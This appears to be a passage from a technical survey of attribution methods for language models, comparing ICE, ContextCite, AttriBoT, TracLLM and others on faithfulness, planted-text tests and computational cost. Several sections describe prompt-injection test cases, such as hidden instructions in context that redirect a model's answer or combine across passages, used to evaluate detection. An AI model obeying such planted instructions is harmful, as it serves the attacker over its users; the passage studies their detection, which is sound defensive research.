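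Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models. But on one model, this average depends heavily on BoolQ, where scores were several times as large as on most other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention and value zeroing would have higher averages than Grad-ELLM on that model. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but averaging over datasets with such different scales can still be misleading about which method is best.

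### Comparing attributions with random ones

A large effect from removing high-scoring tokens is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful if removing any other tokens would have the same effect. DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random scores as a reference. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes this comparison part of the test and repeats it with different replacements for the removed tokens.

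ICE keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and deletes or replaces the rest. It then calculates how much of the original prediction remains:

retention = (score with selected tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

In the example given for ICE, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the full phrase's 0.28 increase over the empty input, a retention of 0.79. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. If the chosen tokens have higher retention than 46 of the random sets, the win rate is 92%. A win rate of 50% would be no better than chance.

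Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven generative language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, though all four tasks were English classification tasks rather than generation. One version of the test deleted the tokens that were not selected. The other version, called retrieved infill, replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding words on a list of those that could reveal the label. The table shows win rates for attention.

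| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieved infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention did slightly better than gradients under deletion (86.4% against 83.7%) but far worse under retrieved infill (42.6% against 83.4%). In 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the replacement moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. Infill usually gave higher win rates than deletion on the long IMDb reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very strange text.

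Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these involved gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call attributions with win rates below 50% "anti-faithful", though six of the 18 were above 47%, which is hardly different from chance. Others were clearly worse, such as gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5%. In some film reviews, gradients for Llama-3.1 ranked the opening "a" above every adjective.

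A separate comparison on models' reasoning steps shows why comparing against random sets matters. Standard comprehensiveness and ICE disagreed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of these, comprehensiveness was high even though the chosen steps did not clearly beat random ones. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.86 for comprehensiveness on film reviews but had a win rate of only 20%. The thresholds for a "high" result are arbitrary, but a gap this large does not depend on their exact values.

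ICE also provides evidence that faithfulness and plausibility are separate. On e-SNLI, the correlation between an attribution's win rate and its overlap with human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models. With roughly 350 to 490 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

An attribution could have a high win rate against random tokens and still be far from the best possible. Normalized AOPC measures that distance, so it complements the win rate. Agreement between deletion and infill is encouraging but not conclusive, because both can produce unnatural text, such as Basu and Chakraborty's infill example, "gorgeous a seductive an". The wording of the instructions also affects the win rate, which ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% for GPT-2's attention across five prompts for the same film-review task.

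### Planting the evidence

Researchers can test an attribution method by adding text that should determine the response and checking whether the method identifies it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a context to change a model's answer, then attributed the new answer with ContextCite. Some instructions were handwritten, and others came from an automated search for effective wording. For both kinds, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

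Such tests don't need anyone to judge whether an explanation looks right, and they closely match the practical task of finding an attack. But they use unusually influential text. A method that finds one sentence controlling the whole answer may do poorly when ten sentences each contribute a little. Planting several copies of the same instruction makes the test harder. When Wang and colleagues planted five, leave-one-out missed most of them.

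The main weakness of testing attribution methods with planted text is that the model may not have used that text. If the model has memorised Cassini's launch date, a faithful method should give a low score to a planted sentence containing that date, but it would then fail the test, while a method that only looks for matching words would pass. Datasets with marked supporting sentences have the same problem.

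Adding a false statement to the prompt makes a better test. If the model answers "1997" originally but "1989" after a researcher adds a sentence with that date, the sentence must have influenced the answer and so deserves credit. The test doesn't show how much credit the rest of the prompt deserves.

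## What can be concluded from a high or a low score?

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a faithful score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried using ContextCite to check a model's answers, shorten its context, and find planted text. In all three tasks, a high score marks the text to examine first, and the conclusion depends on a further step.

### Three uses of high scores

For the first two tasks, Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from each of the datasets HotpotQA and Natural Questions. ContextCite then used 256 model runs per answer to find the sentences that contributed most. To check an answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed the same model only these sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. They used the model's probability of replying "yes" as a confidence score. They reasoned that an answer is more likely to be wrong if the text that led to it does not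 support it. To improve an answer, they had the model answer again from the shortened context.

The metric for the checks is AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. The metric for the new answers is F1, the overlap with a reference answer. The table shows the changes in both compared with using the whole context.

| Top sentences used | Checking, HotpotQA | Checking, Natural Questions | Answering, HotpotQA | Answering, Natural Questions |
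|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | – | −1.3% | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | – | +2.7% | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | – | +1.4% | – | +1.3% |
| 64 | – | +1.2% | – | +0.6% |
| 128 | – | −0.4% | – | −0.1% |

Checking worked best with fewer sentences than answering did. On HotpotQA, the model received in full every short document that contained a chosen sentence, so choosing one sentence gave it only one document. The answers were then worse, probably because the questions need facts from several documents.

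The gains are real but small. The best AUC was below 0.7 on HotpotQA and below 0.75 on Natural Questions, while guessing would give 0.5 on both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite only with the full context, so another sensible way of choosing sentences might have helped as much.

The sentences a model relied on for a wrong answer can help it correct that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misinterprets them because of irrelevant text. Removing the irrelevant text helps in those cases, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

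ContextCite detected planted instructions 95% of the time overall, but the rate varied between models. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful automated attacks on Llama-3-8B, compared with 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 automated ones on Phi-3-mini.

In one miss, the planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, when describing a pool player. The instruction changed only a small part of the response, and it ranked in the top three but not first. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation first instead of the planted text. But the model also refused when the planted text was absent, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

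A high score does not show that a passage is malicious, because some source always ranks first, even in a harmless prompt. These tests used only prompts with planted text, so they do not measure the rate of false alarms.

### Do a model's stated reasons depend on the same words?

Attribution scores can also help examine the reasons a model gives for its answers. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions and explain each answer five times. They attributed the answer and each explanation to the words of the question, then measured the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of those words. They collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

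The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, depending on the model and dataset, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. An answer and its explanation thus seem to depend on partly different words, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the attribution method.

A low correlation is only weak evidence that the stated reasons are false. An explanation can be 400 tokens long and may need words that the short answer did not. The model's input also includes its own answer when it writes the explanation, so some of the question's influence may pass through the answer. Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation further.

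The correlation did not help detect wrong answers either. With LIME, the average correlations for correct and incorrect answers differed by at most 0.011 on any dataset.

Admoni and colleagues also checked whether LIME and Integrated Gradients chose the same explanations as the best match for the answer. Given five explanations, the two methods agreed on the best one about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but ranking the explanations at random would produce the same figures.

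When the models were trained to prefer explanations that matched the answer better, the LIME correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21 for the larger model on one dataset. The improvements largely disappeared when measured with a different attribution method from the one used in training. A good match under one method is therefore not enough to call an explanation faithful.

### What a high score leaves open

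A high leave-one-out score means that the original response becomes much less likely without the source, but the model might still give the same answer. Without Cassini sentence A, for example, "1997" could still be the likeliest answer, with a probability of 0.45. A low score can also accompany a change of answer. If a model is choosing between two answers, a fall in the original answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the model's preference, although the score is only 0.04 nats. The analyst has to look at the rival answers or have the model respond again without the source to find out whether the answer would change.

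A source can also score high without containing any evidence for the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical link to the correct answer but still improve a prediction, typically by cancelling out something misleading in another input. As an invented example, a shop's till holds £20 at opening time and £520 at closing time. A model has to subtract the £20 to work out the day's takings, even though the opening amount is unrelated to how much the shop sold.

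Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all give non-zero scores to inputs that the model uses but that are not related to the answer by themselves. These scores are correct for someone who wants to know what the model used, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs are related to the answer on their own, which is often the aim in medicine or genetics.

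### Why a score may be low

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia. The top-ranked sentence in the supplied article identifies Askin as a Liberal premier of New South Wales, but it scored only 0.04, while the top sentence for an answer about a musician scored 1.8. The low score doesn't show whether the model had learned Askin's party in training or could infer it from the rest of the article.

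Extra runs can often distinguish between the possibilities. The figures below are invented and are in nats. In every row, removing the source lowers the response's score by 0.1.

| Reason for the low score | All sources | Without this source | This source alone | No sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source is irrelevant | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| Another source has the same fact | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
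| The model already knew the fact | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Running the model with only this source reveals the duplicate, and running it with no sources reveals the stored knowledge. In the last row, however, an irrelevant source could produce the same four numbers as a relevant one, because neither can add much. Someone has to read the source to check whether it supports the answer.

The response itself can also contain the missing information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so attributing it separately may give the passage with the birth date a score near zero. Attributing the two sentences together avoids this.

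### When the model already knew the answer

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines stored knowledge by teaching facts to a model and comparing its attributions before and after. It uses 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages of context. Three passages come from the fine-tuning text and three from text the model did not see in fine-tuning. The models clearly learned from fine-tuning, since Llama 3 8B's accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6%.

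The study then ranked the passages with four methods and compared the rankings from the two versions of the model. It used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. On Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 0.43 for TokenShapley, 0.42 for ContextCite, and 0.36 for both AttriBoT and TracLLM. Two random orders of six passages have an average overlap of about 0.32, so little of the original ranking remained. The overlap was at most 0.56 on the two larger or newer Qwen models.

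Some of this change may have nothing to do with the learned facts. Passages with similar scores can easily swap places, and the study has no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text.

A second test measured how well the scores identified which passages came from the fine-tuning text. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage counted as new if it had at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as already known otherwise. The most accurate method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

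That result is less surprising than it looks, because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly without context. No passage had much to add, whichever text it came from. The labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model had learned the particular fact in it.

The paper argues that a faithful score should stay the same when the model learns the fact, because the passage still contributes to a correct answer. Its practical reason is that a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to verify the answer.

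A score that measures the effect of removing a passage should fall after fine-tuning, because removing the passage then makes less difference. On the causal view, a constant score would therefore be wrong. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, while those from TokenShapley, which compares hidden states, changed only slightly. Someone who needs to show readers evidence for an answer needs corroborative attribution, and should check directly whether each passage supports the answer.

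The causal view misses cases where a model reads a fact from the passage but could also have recalled it, because removing the passage may not change the output. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) looked for the difference between reading and recall in the model's hidden states. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states from prompts where only one source of knowledge was available. Either the model had to recall a name missing from the text, or the text contained a name that the model could not recall.

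On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes told these cases apart with F1 scores of about 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers that used only the wording of the prompts reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

Brink and colleagues then tested questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage. The probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. If these classifications are right, models often use a passage whose removal would hardly matter, which supports the concern raised in the paper about low scores. But the probe was not trained on such questions, and nobody knows the correct labels for them. Its performance also fell to 0.724 when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, which suggests that it partly detects whether the answer appears in the text. It also does not identify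 which of several passages the model used.

Knowing the source of an answer does not establish whether the answer is correct. Brink and colleagues found up to about 70% more errors when the model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and about 30% more when it relied on memory even though the passage contained the answer. Many answers from the appropriate source were still wrong.

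### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that such predictions can be no better than random guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear and the model could be any of a moderately varied set of functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition on the model. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model, which is the same idea as the additivity axiom for Shapley values.

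Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. An invented example shows where the difficulty comes from. Two models take a single number x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2.

| x | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (real input) | 2 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.89 |

The outputs of f and g both rise by 2 between the baseline and the real input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 2 in both models. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers that of g. Halving x halves the output of f but leaves the output of g unchanged.

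Suppose someone sees only the attribution of 2 and uses a rule that predicts a rise with probability q. The rule is right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q, so its average accuracy over the two models is one half, the same as a coin toss. The problem extends to models with more inputs. By linearity, adding the same function of other inputs to f and g changes both sets of attributions by the same amounts, so the attributions still do not distinguish the models.

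A similar problem arises with prompts, even when the only change is to remove a passage, because duplicated passages and passages that work only together can have the same Shapley values. The choice of baseline also limits what a score can show. In the Captum example, a comparison of Palm Coast with Seattle can't be used to predict the effect of naming Miami instead.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are useless for a typical network. Knowledge about the model can also rule out the worst case. For example, if the analyst knows that a model is linear, dividing an input's attribution by the input's distance from the baseline gives the exact slope.

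The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. By definition, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small change, but replacing a word is rarely a small change. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out either when sources overlap, and leave-one-out exactly measures the effect of one particular removal.

The most reliable way to find out how changing an input would affect the output is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating precisely what the attribution is for, then considering repeated evaluations of the model, which can outperform more complex attribution methods. This is often practical for prompts. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether a different date would change the answer can edit the date and generate a new response.

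### Which inferences are sound?

The inferences below hold for the stated response and replacement. Claims about the real world, such as whether a source is true, need separate evidence.

| Score | Sound inference | Needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How much removing this source alone changes the likelihood of the response | The effect of removing several sources together |
| Marginalised likelihood contrast | Whether the actual token makes the response likelier than it is on average over the substitutes | The effect of one particular substitution |
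| Shapley value | The source's average contribution over all orders of adding sources | Whether the source is necessary or has a duplicate |
| Surrogate coefficient | The source's approximate effect in ablations like those sampled, if the surrogate predicts new ones well | The effect of small edits to the full prompt |
| Gradient | The effect of a very small change to the token's embedding | The effect of removing or replacing the token |
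| Integrated Gradients | The token's share of the difference from the baseline along the chosen path, if the shares add up | The effect of changing that token alone |
| Attention weight | How strongly one attention head draws on a position | Any effect on the response |
| AT2 score | A prediction of which sources matter most when removed | The actual effect of removing a source from this prompt |
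| Change after regeneration | How an edit changes the answers the model tends to give | How much the recorded answer relied on the edited text |

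## How much computation do the methods need?

Running a model on one changed prompt shows the effect of that change, but explaining a whole prompt takes many changes, and the number varies greatly between methods. The example used here is a prompt of 4,000 tokens in 100 sentences of 40 tokens each, with a short response and a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size used in Llama 3. The last column of the table assumes a machine that takes one second for a forward pass over the full prompt.

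| Method | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence alone in the prompt | 100 | 1 second |
| One gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2–3 seconds |
| ContextCite | 64 | 32 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward | 40–60 seconds |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 100 | 99 seconds |
| Leave-one-out by token | 4,000 | 67 minutes |
| Shapley values by sentence, 1,000 random orders | 99,000 | 14 hours |
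| Marginalised likelihood contrast by token | 513 million | 16 years |
| Exact Shapley values by sentence | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²² years |

The counts for ablation methods leave out one run on the unaltered prompt. Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite uses 64 ablations by default, although it often did well with 32. The marginalised likelihood contrast takes so long because it tries all 128,256 vocabulary entries in each of the 4,000 positions.

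Sampling a thousand random orders would reduce the standard error of the Shapley value for a redundant source, such as Cassini sentence A, to about 0.06 nats. DeltaTrace needs two runs and a backward calculation, and ProxySPEX needs 1,300 to 5,300 runs to find interactions among 100 sources. AT2 needs less than half a forward pass per response, but it must first be trained, which takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes.

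### Why some runs cost more than others

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes 2PT arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the 4,000-token prompt takes about 64 trillion operations. A one-sentence prompt takes a hundredth of that, so scoring each sentence alone takes 100 runs but only as much computation as one full-length run. ContextCite's ablations keep half of the sentences on average, so each takes about half as much computation as a leave-one-out ablation.

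Wang and colleagues' timings on Llama-3.1-8B fit this rule well. They split documents from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, into 100-word passages, about 112 per document. Leave-one-out took 192 seconds per document, while scoring each passage alone took 4 seconds with the same number of runs. They ran ContextCite with 500 ablations, which should take 2.2 times as long as leave-one-out if each ablated document is half the original length, and it took 2.1 times as long.

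The timings also show how the methods scale with input length. The stories in another dataset, NarrativeQA, were 64% longer on average. ContextCite took 1.6 times as long on these as on MuSiQue, but leave-one-out took 2.4 times as long because it needed more runs and each run was longer. On very long prompts, every method needs more computation than the rule predicts, because the rule leaves out the part of attention that grows with the square of the length.

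A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass if the software computes gradients only for the inputs, and about twice as much if it also computes them for the model's weights, as in training. It also needs more memory, because it reuses intermediate results from each layer, most of which an ordinary forward pass can discard once the next layer has used them. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers, storing one vector per token at each layer takes about 1 gigabyte for the 4,000-token prompt, and the software usually has to store several. It can recompute these results instead, which saves memory but takes longer.

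On MuSiQue, one gradient took 8.8 seconds, about as long as five leave-one-out runs. This speed was of little use, because only 6% of the passages with the largest gradients contained the planted instruction that Wang and colleagues were looking for.

An analyst with many processors can run independent ablations at the same time. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

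AttriBoT (Liu and colleagues) combines several ways of making leave-one-out faster. Only one of them, reusing earlier computation, leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors. In a left-to-right model, the results at each position depend only on that position and the ones before it, so deleting sentence 60 does not affect the results for sentences 1 to 59. Software can store the keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from each position, and restart from the point of deletion.

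Over the 100 ablations in the example, the model then processes 4,950 sentences instead of 9,900. This should double the speed, but in practice leave-one-out ran about 1.6 times as fast. The same trick barely helps ContextCite, because when each sentence has a 50% chance of deletion, only one sentence on average comes before the first deletion. It doesn't work for models that process text in both directions, because a deletion can change the results at every position.

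Another shortcut is to search from coarse to fine, as MExGen does. AttriBoT ablates whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores, and then ablates single sentences in a prompt made up only of the kept paragraphs. If the 100 sentences form ten paragraphs of ten and the method keeps two, the work is:

- Ten runs with 90 sentences each, or 900 sentences.
- Twenty runs with 19 sentences each, or 380 sentences.

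The 1,280 sentences are about an eighth of the original 9,900. The method assumes that a paragraph's score shows whether it contains important sentences. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, the score for removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But like MExGen, the method can discard both paragraphs when two state the same fact.

If only one of the two sentences drops out, the other's score rises. In the Cassini example, sentence A has a leave-one-out score of 0.6 nats when B is in the prompt and 4.2 when it isn't. The second stage of the search therefore measures importance within the shortened prompt, which may differ from importance in the original.

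AttriBoT can also use a smaller proxy model to rescore the large model's response under each ablation. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one cuts the computation by a factor of about nine. On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.94 with the large model's, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse.

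High average correlations do not rule out errors in particular cases. If the large model has memorised a fact that the small one never learned, the small model's output will depend on a passage that barely affects the large model's. A compromise is to select the most promising sentences with the proxy and rescore only those with the large model. Ten sentences selected by the 8-billion-parameter proxy included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model.

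Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings. Attribution then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. At that speed, agreement with the sentences people marked as important in HotpotQA was about 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out.

Liu and colleagues mainly judged the methods by how well they found the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT was the most accurate for a given amount of computation in nearly all comparisons, although attention weights were competitive on Qwen 2.5 72B. The test favours AttriBoT over ContextCite, which is not designed to estimate leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT also shares leave-one-out's main weakness, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicate text from the prompt first.

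### Searching a long context with TracLLM

TracLLM uses a coarse-to-fine search that can work with Shapley values. To find the five most important of the 100 sentences, it would:

1. Split the prompt into eight groups of 12 or 13 sentences.
2. Score the groups and keep the five with the highest scores.
3. Cut each remaining group in half and score the halves in a prompt without the discarded sentences.
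4. Repeat until every group is a single sentence.

With 20 random orders in each round, the search takes fewer than 1,000 runs, compared with about 2,000 for 20 orders of all 100 sentences. The prompts also get shorter as the search discards groups, so it needs about a fifth of the total computation.

TracLLM's speed advantage grows with the length of the context. On the NarrativeQA stories, TracLLM took 645 seconds, and 96% of the passages it chose contained the planted instruction. Shapley values with 20 orders took 4,280 seconds, and 93% of the chosen passages contained the instruction. For one artificial context of 40,000 words, TracLLM was 18 times faster. These results are for the full version, which also runs the search with leave-one-out scores and with scores for each group alone, then keeps each passage's highest score.

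Ten minutes is still a long time, given that scoring each passage alone found the same instructions almost as accurately in 5 seconds. But a search with Shapley values is clearly better when planted texts work only together. In one test, a planted text stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea." and another told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, compared with 14% for scoring each passage alone.

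Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible text under three conditions:

- The output appears only when all of the responsible texts are present, or it appears whenever at least one of them is.
- The search keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible texts.
- The search uses exact Shapley values of a yes-or-no score, which is 1 if the model gives the output and 0 if it does not.

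Under these conditions, a group's Shapley value is positive if it contains a responsible text and zero otherwise, so the search never discards a group with a responsible text. Real prompts can break the first condition, for example when a correct passage makes a planted false answer less likely. The software also departs from the third condition, because it estimates Shapley values from a few random orders and uses the probability of the output. The proof explains why the search should work for simple attacks, but it does not guarantee the results of a particular run.

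The second condition is easier to deal with. After finding five texts, an analyst can remove them, check whether the output changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions, this procedure took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the affected passages.

### Trying only the likely replacements

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* proposes restricting the marginalised likelihood contrast to the most likely replacements, but does not test this. Keeping 100 candidates per position would cut the example from 513 million runs to 400,000, which would take about 4.6 days at one second per run.

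Choosing the candidates is difficult because weighting a replacement requires a run to check its fit with the later text, and the shortcut is supposed to avoid that run. A single pass gives the model's next-token probabilities, but these don't account for the later text. A model such as BERT uses the text on both sides, but its probabilities may differ from those of the model under study.

An unlikely replacement can also have a large effect on the score. Suppose the response has a probability of one in a million with the actual token and with all the usual replacements, but a rare replacement with a weight of 0.001 raises that probability to 0.01. The rare replacement adds 0.00001 to the average, ten times as much as all the others combined. Leaving it out would change the score from −2.4 nats to about zero.

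### Estimating every leave-one-out score from a few calls

All these shortcuts can fail without warning. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with a proven limit on its error. Under an assumption about the model, the number of calls the algorithm needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length of the prompt.

The algorithm gives each token a variable that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). Values in between reduce other positions' attention to the token. The score of the response is a function of these variables, and the algorithm expands this function as a Taylor series around the full prompt. First-degree terms contain one variable, second-degree terms contain the product of two variables or the square of one, and so on. Removing a single token changes only its own variable to 1, so the change in the score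 is the sum of the terms that contain only that variable.

The gradient gives every first-degree term at once. To estimate the other terms, the algorithm computes how the gradient changes when all the dials move in a random direction. Suppose the first token has a second-degree coefficient of 3, and its interaction with a second token contributes 1. If their dials move by g₁ and g₂, each randomly +1 or −1, the first entry of the gradient changes in proportion to 3g₁ + g₂. Multiplying this by g₁ gives 4 when the signs match and 2 when they differ. The interaction cancels out on average, leaving 3, the coefficient the algorithm needs. The actual algorithm uses random complex numbers, which also work for higher degrees.

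Interactions add noise to these estimates, so the algorithm estimates how noisy each token's result is and measures the noisiest tokens by ordinary ablation. The algorithm requires an assumption called stability, which ensures that few tokens need this extra measurement. Under stability, for each degree r, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients is at most α/4ʳ, where α is a constant that does not grow with prompt length. Effects that involve high powers or many tokens at once must therefore be very small.

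To keep every error below ε times α, the algorithm needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε calls. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 12 times as many calls. Each call takes more computation than a forward pass because it involves a backward pass and several orders of derivatives. If the series stops at degree N, the computation grows in proportion to N log N and the memory in proportion to N. For ε = 0.01, N is about 3 or 4.

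The formula also leaves out a large constant factor. With the constants used in the proof, ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure require over 110,000 calls. Removing each token in turn would be much faster for the 4,000-token prompt, and the algorithm does this whenever it takes fewer calls. The guarantee therefore matters mainly for extremely long prompts, unless much smaller constants are enough in practice.

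Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if it learns about the model only through calls that can return the score, its gradient, and the gradient's derivatives in a chosen direction. The proof uses scores with only second-degree terms, whose random coefficients form a square table. The leave-one-out effects are the entries on the table's diagonal, and each call reveals only two weighted sums of its columns. After too few calls, at least half of the diagonal entries are still partly random, so at least one estimate is likely to be far off. The result does not apply to methods that exploit the model's structure, for example by reusing stored keys and values.

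In the only test on a language model, Liaw and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct what colour a heated coating turns and supplied 12 short news items, of which only the seventh contained the answer. They measured that item's effect directly and used eight random directions to estimate the effects of the other 11. The coefficients became smaller over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an older sketching method. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that 12 ordinary ablations might be faster.

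One prompt with 12 sources cannot show whether α stays the same as prompts grow. The test also left out the source for which stability is most doubtful. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = −5e^(−x), turning a dial from 0 to 1 lowers x from 4 to 0. The first five terms of the series grow before they shrink, with sizes of 0.37, 0.73, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.78 nats. The first four add up to only 3.05 of the true 4.91 nats. For this function, α would have to be about 81,000 nats, so with ε = 0.01 the guarantee would allow an error of more than 800 nats. Liaw and colleagues sensibly avoided the problem by measuring the decisive source directly.

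### Closed models and log-probabilities

Anyone who has a model's weights can easily rescore a fixed response. Users of closed models depend on what the provider's interface returns, which has become less predictable. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns each generated token's log-probability and up to five likely alternatives. In the OpenAI forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the option. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reported in January 2026 that the option worked on those models with reasoning turned off, but not when the request also specified an output format.

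A user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. *API Coverage*, an unofficial list of the settings in Anthropic's interface, includes none for log-probabilities. These sources are mostly users' reports, and none covers the later GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so an analyst should send a test request before planning a study around log-probabilities.

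Even if a provider returns log-probabilities for generated tokens, they may not cover the original answer, because the model may write a different one after an ablation. If the original answer is a single token, it may still appear among the listed alternatives. For longer answers, the analyst has to supply the beginning of the original response and ask for the next token, which takes one request per response token. Anthropic lets users supply the start of a response on only some models.

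A method can also generate new answers and compare them with the original, as TokenSHAP and MExGen do. Generating an answer takes one forward pass per token, while scoring an existing answer takes a single pass. If the model always picks the most likely token, one answer per ablation is enough, but the analyst will miss any change in probability that does not alter the text. If the model samples its answers, the analyst needs many answers per ablation to measure a small effect.

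For example, removing Cassini sentence C lowers the probability of "1997" from 0.82 to 0.74. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the analyst would need about 213 answers to each version of the prompt. Collecting that many for the original prompt and each of the 100 ablations would take about 21,500 answers, compared with 101 scoring passes. If every request includes the whole prompt, the answers would require about 86 million input tokens. Halving the standard error would take four times as many answers.

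A rougher score can save many of these requests. TracLLM tested its search on GPT-4o-mini by comparing each new answer with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. The search found 90% of the passages with planted instructions, about as many as it found on open models using probabilities. But these instructions made the model give a particular wrong answer, so removing them changed the text noticeably. For subtler effects, an analyst could have an open model score the closed model's response, as AttriBoT does with its proxies. The scores would then describe the open model, so the analyst should check the most important ones by changing the prompt and running the closed model again.
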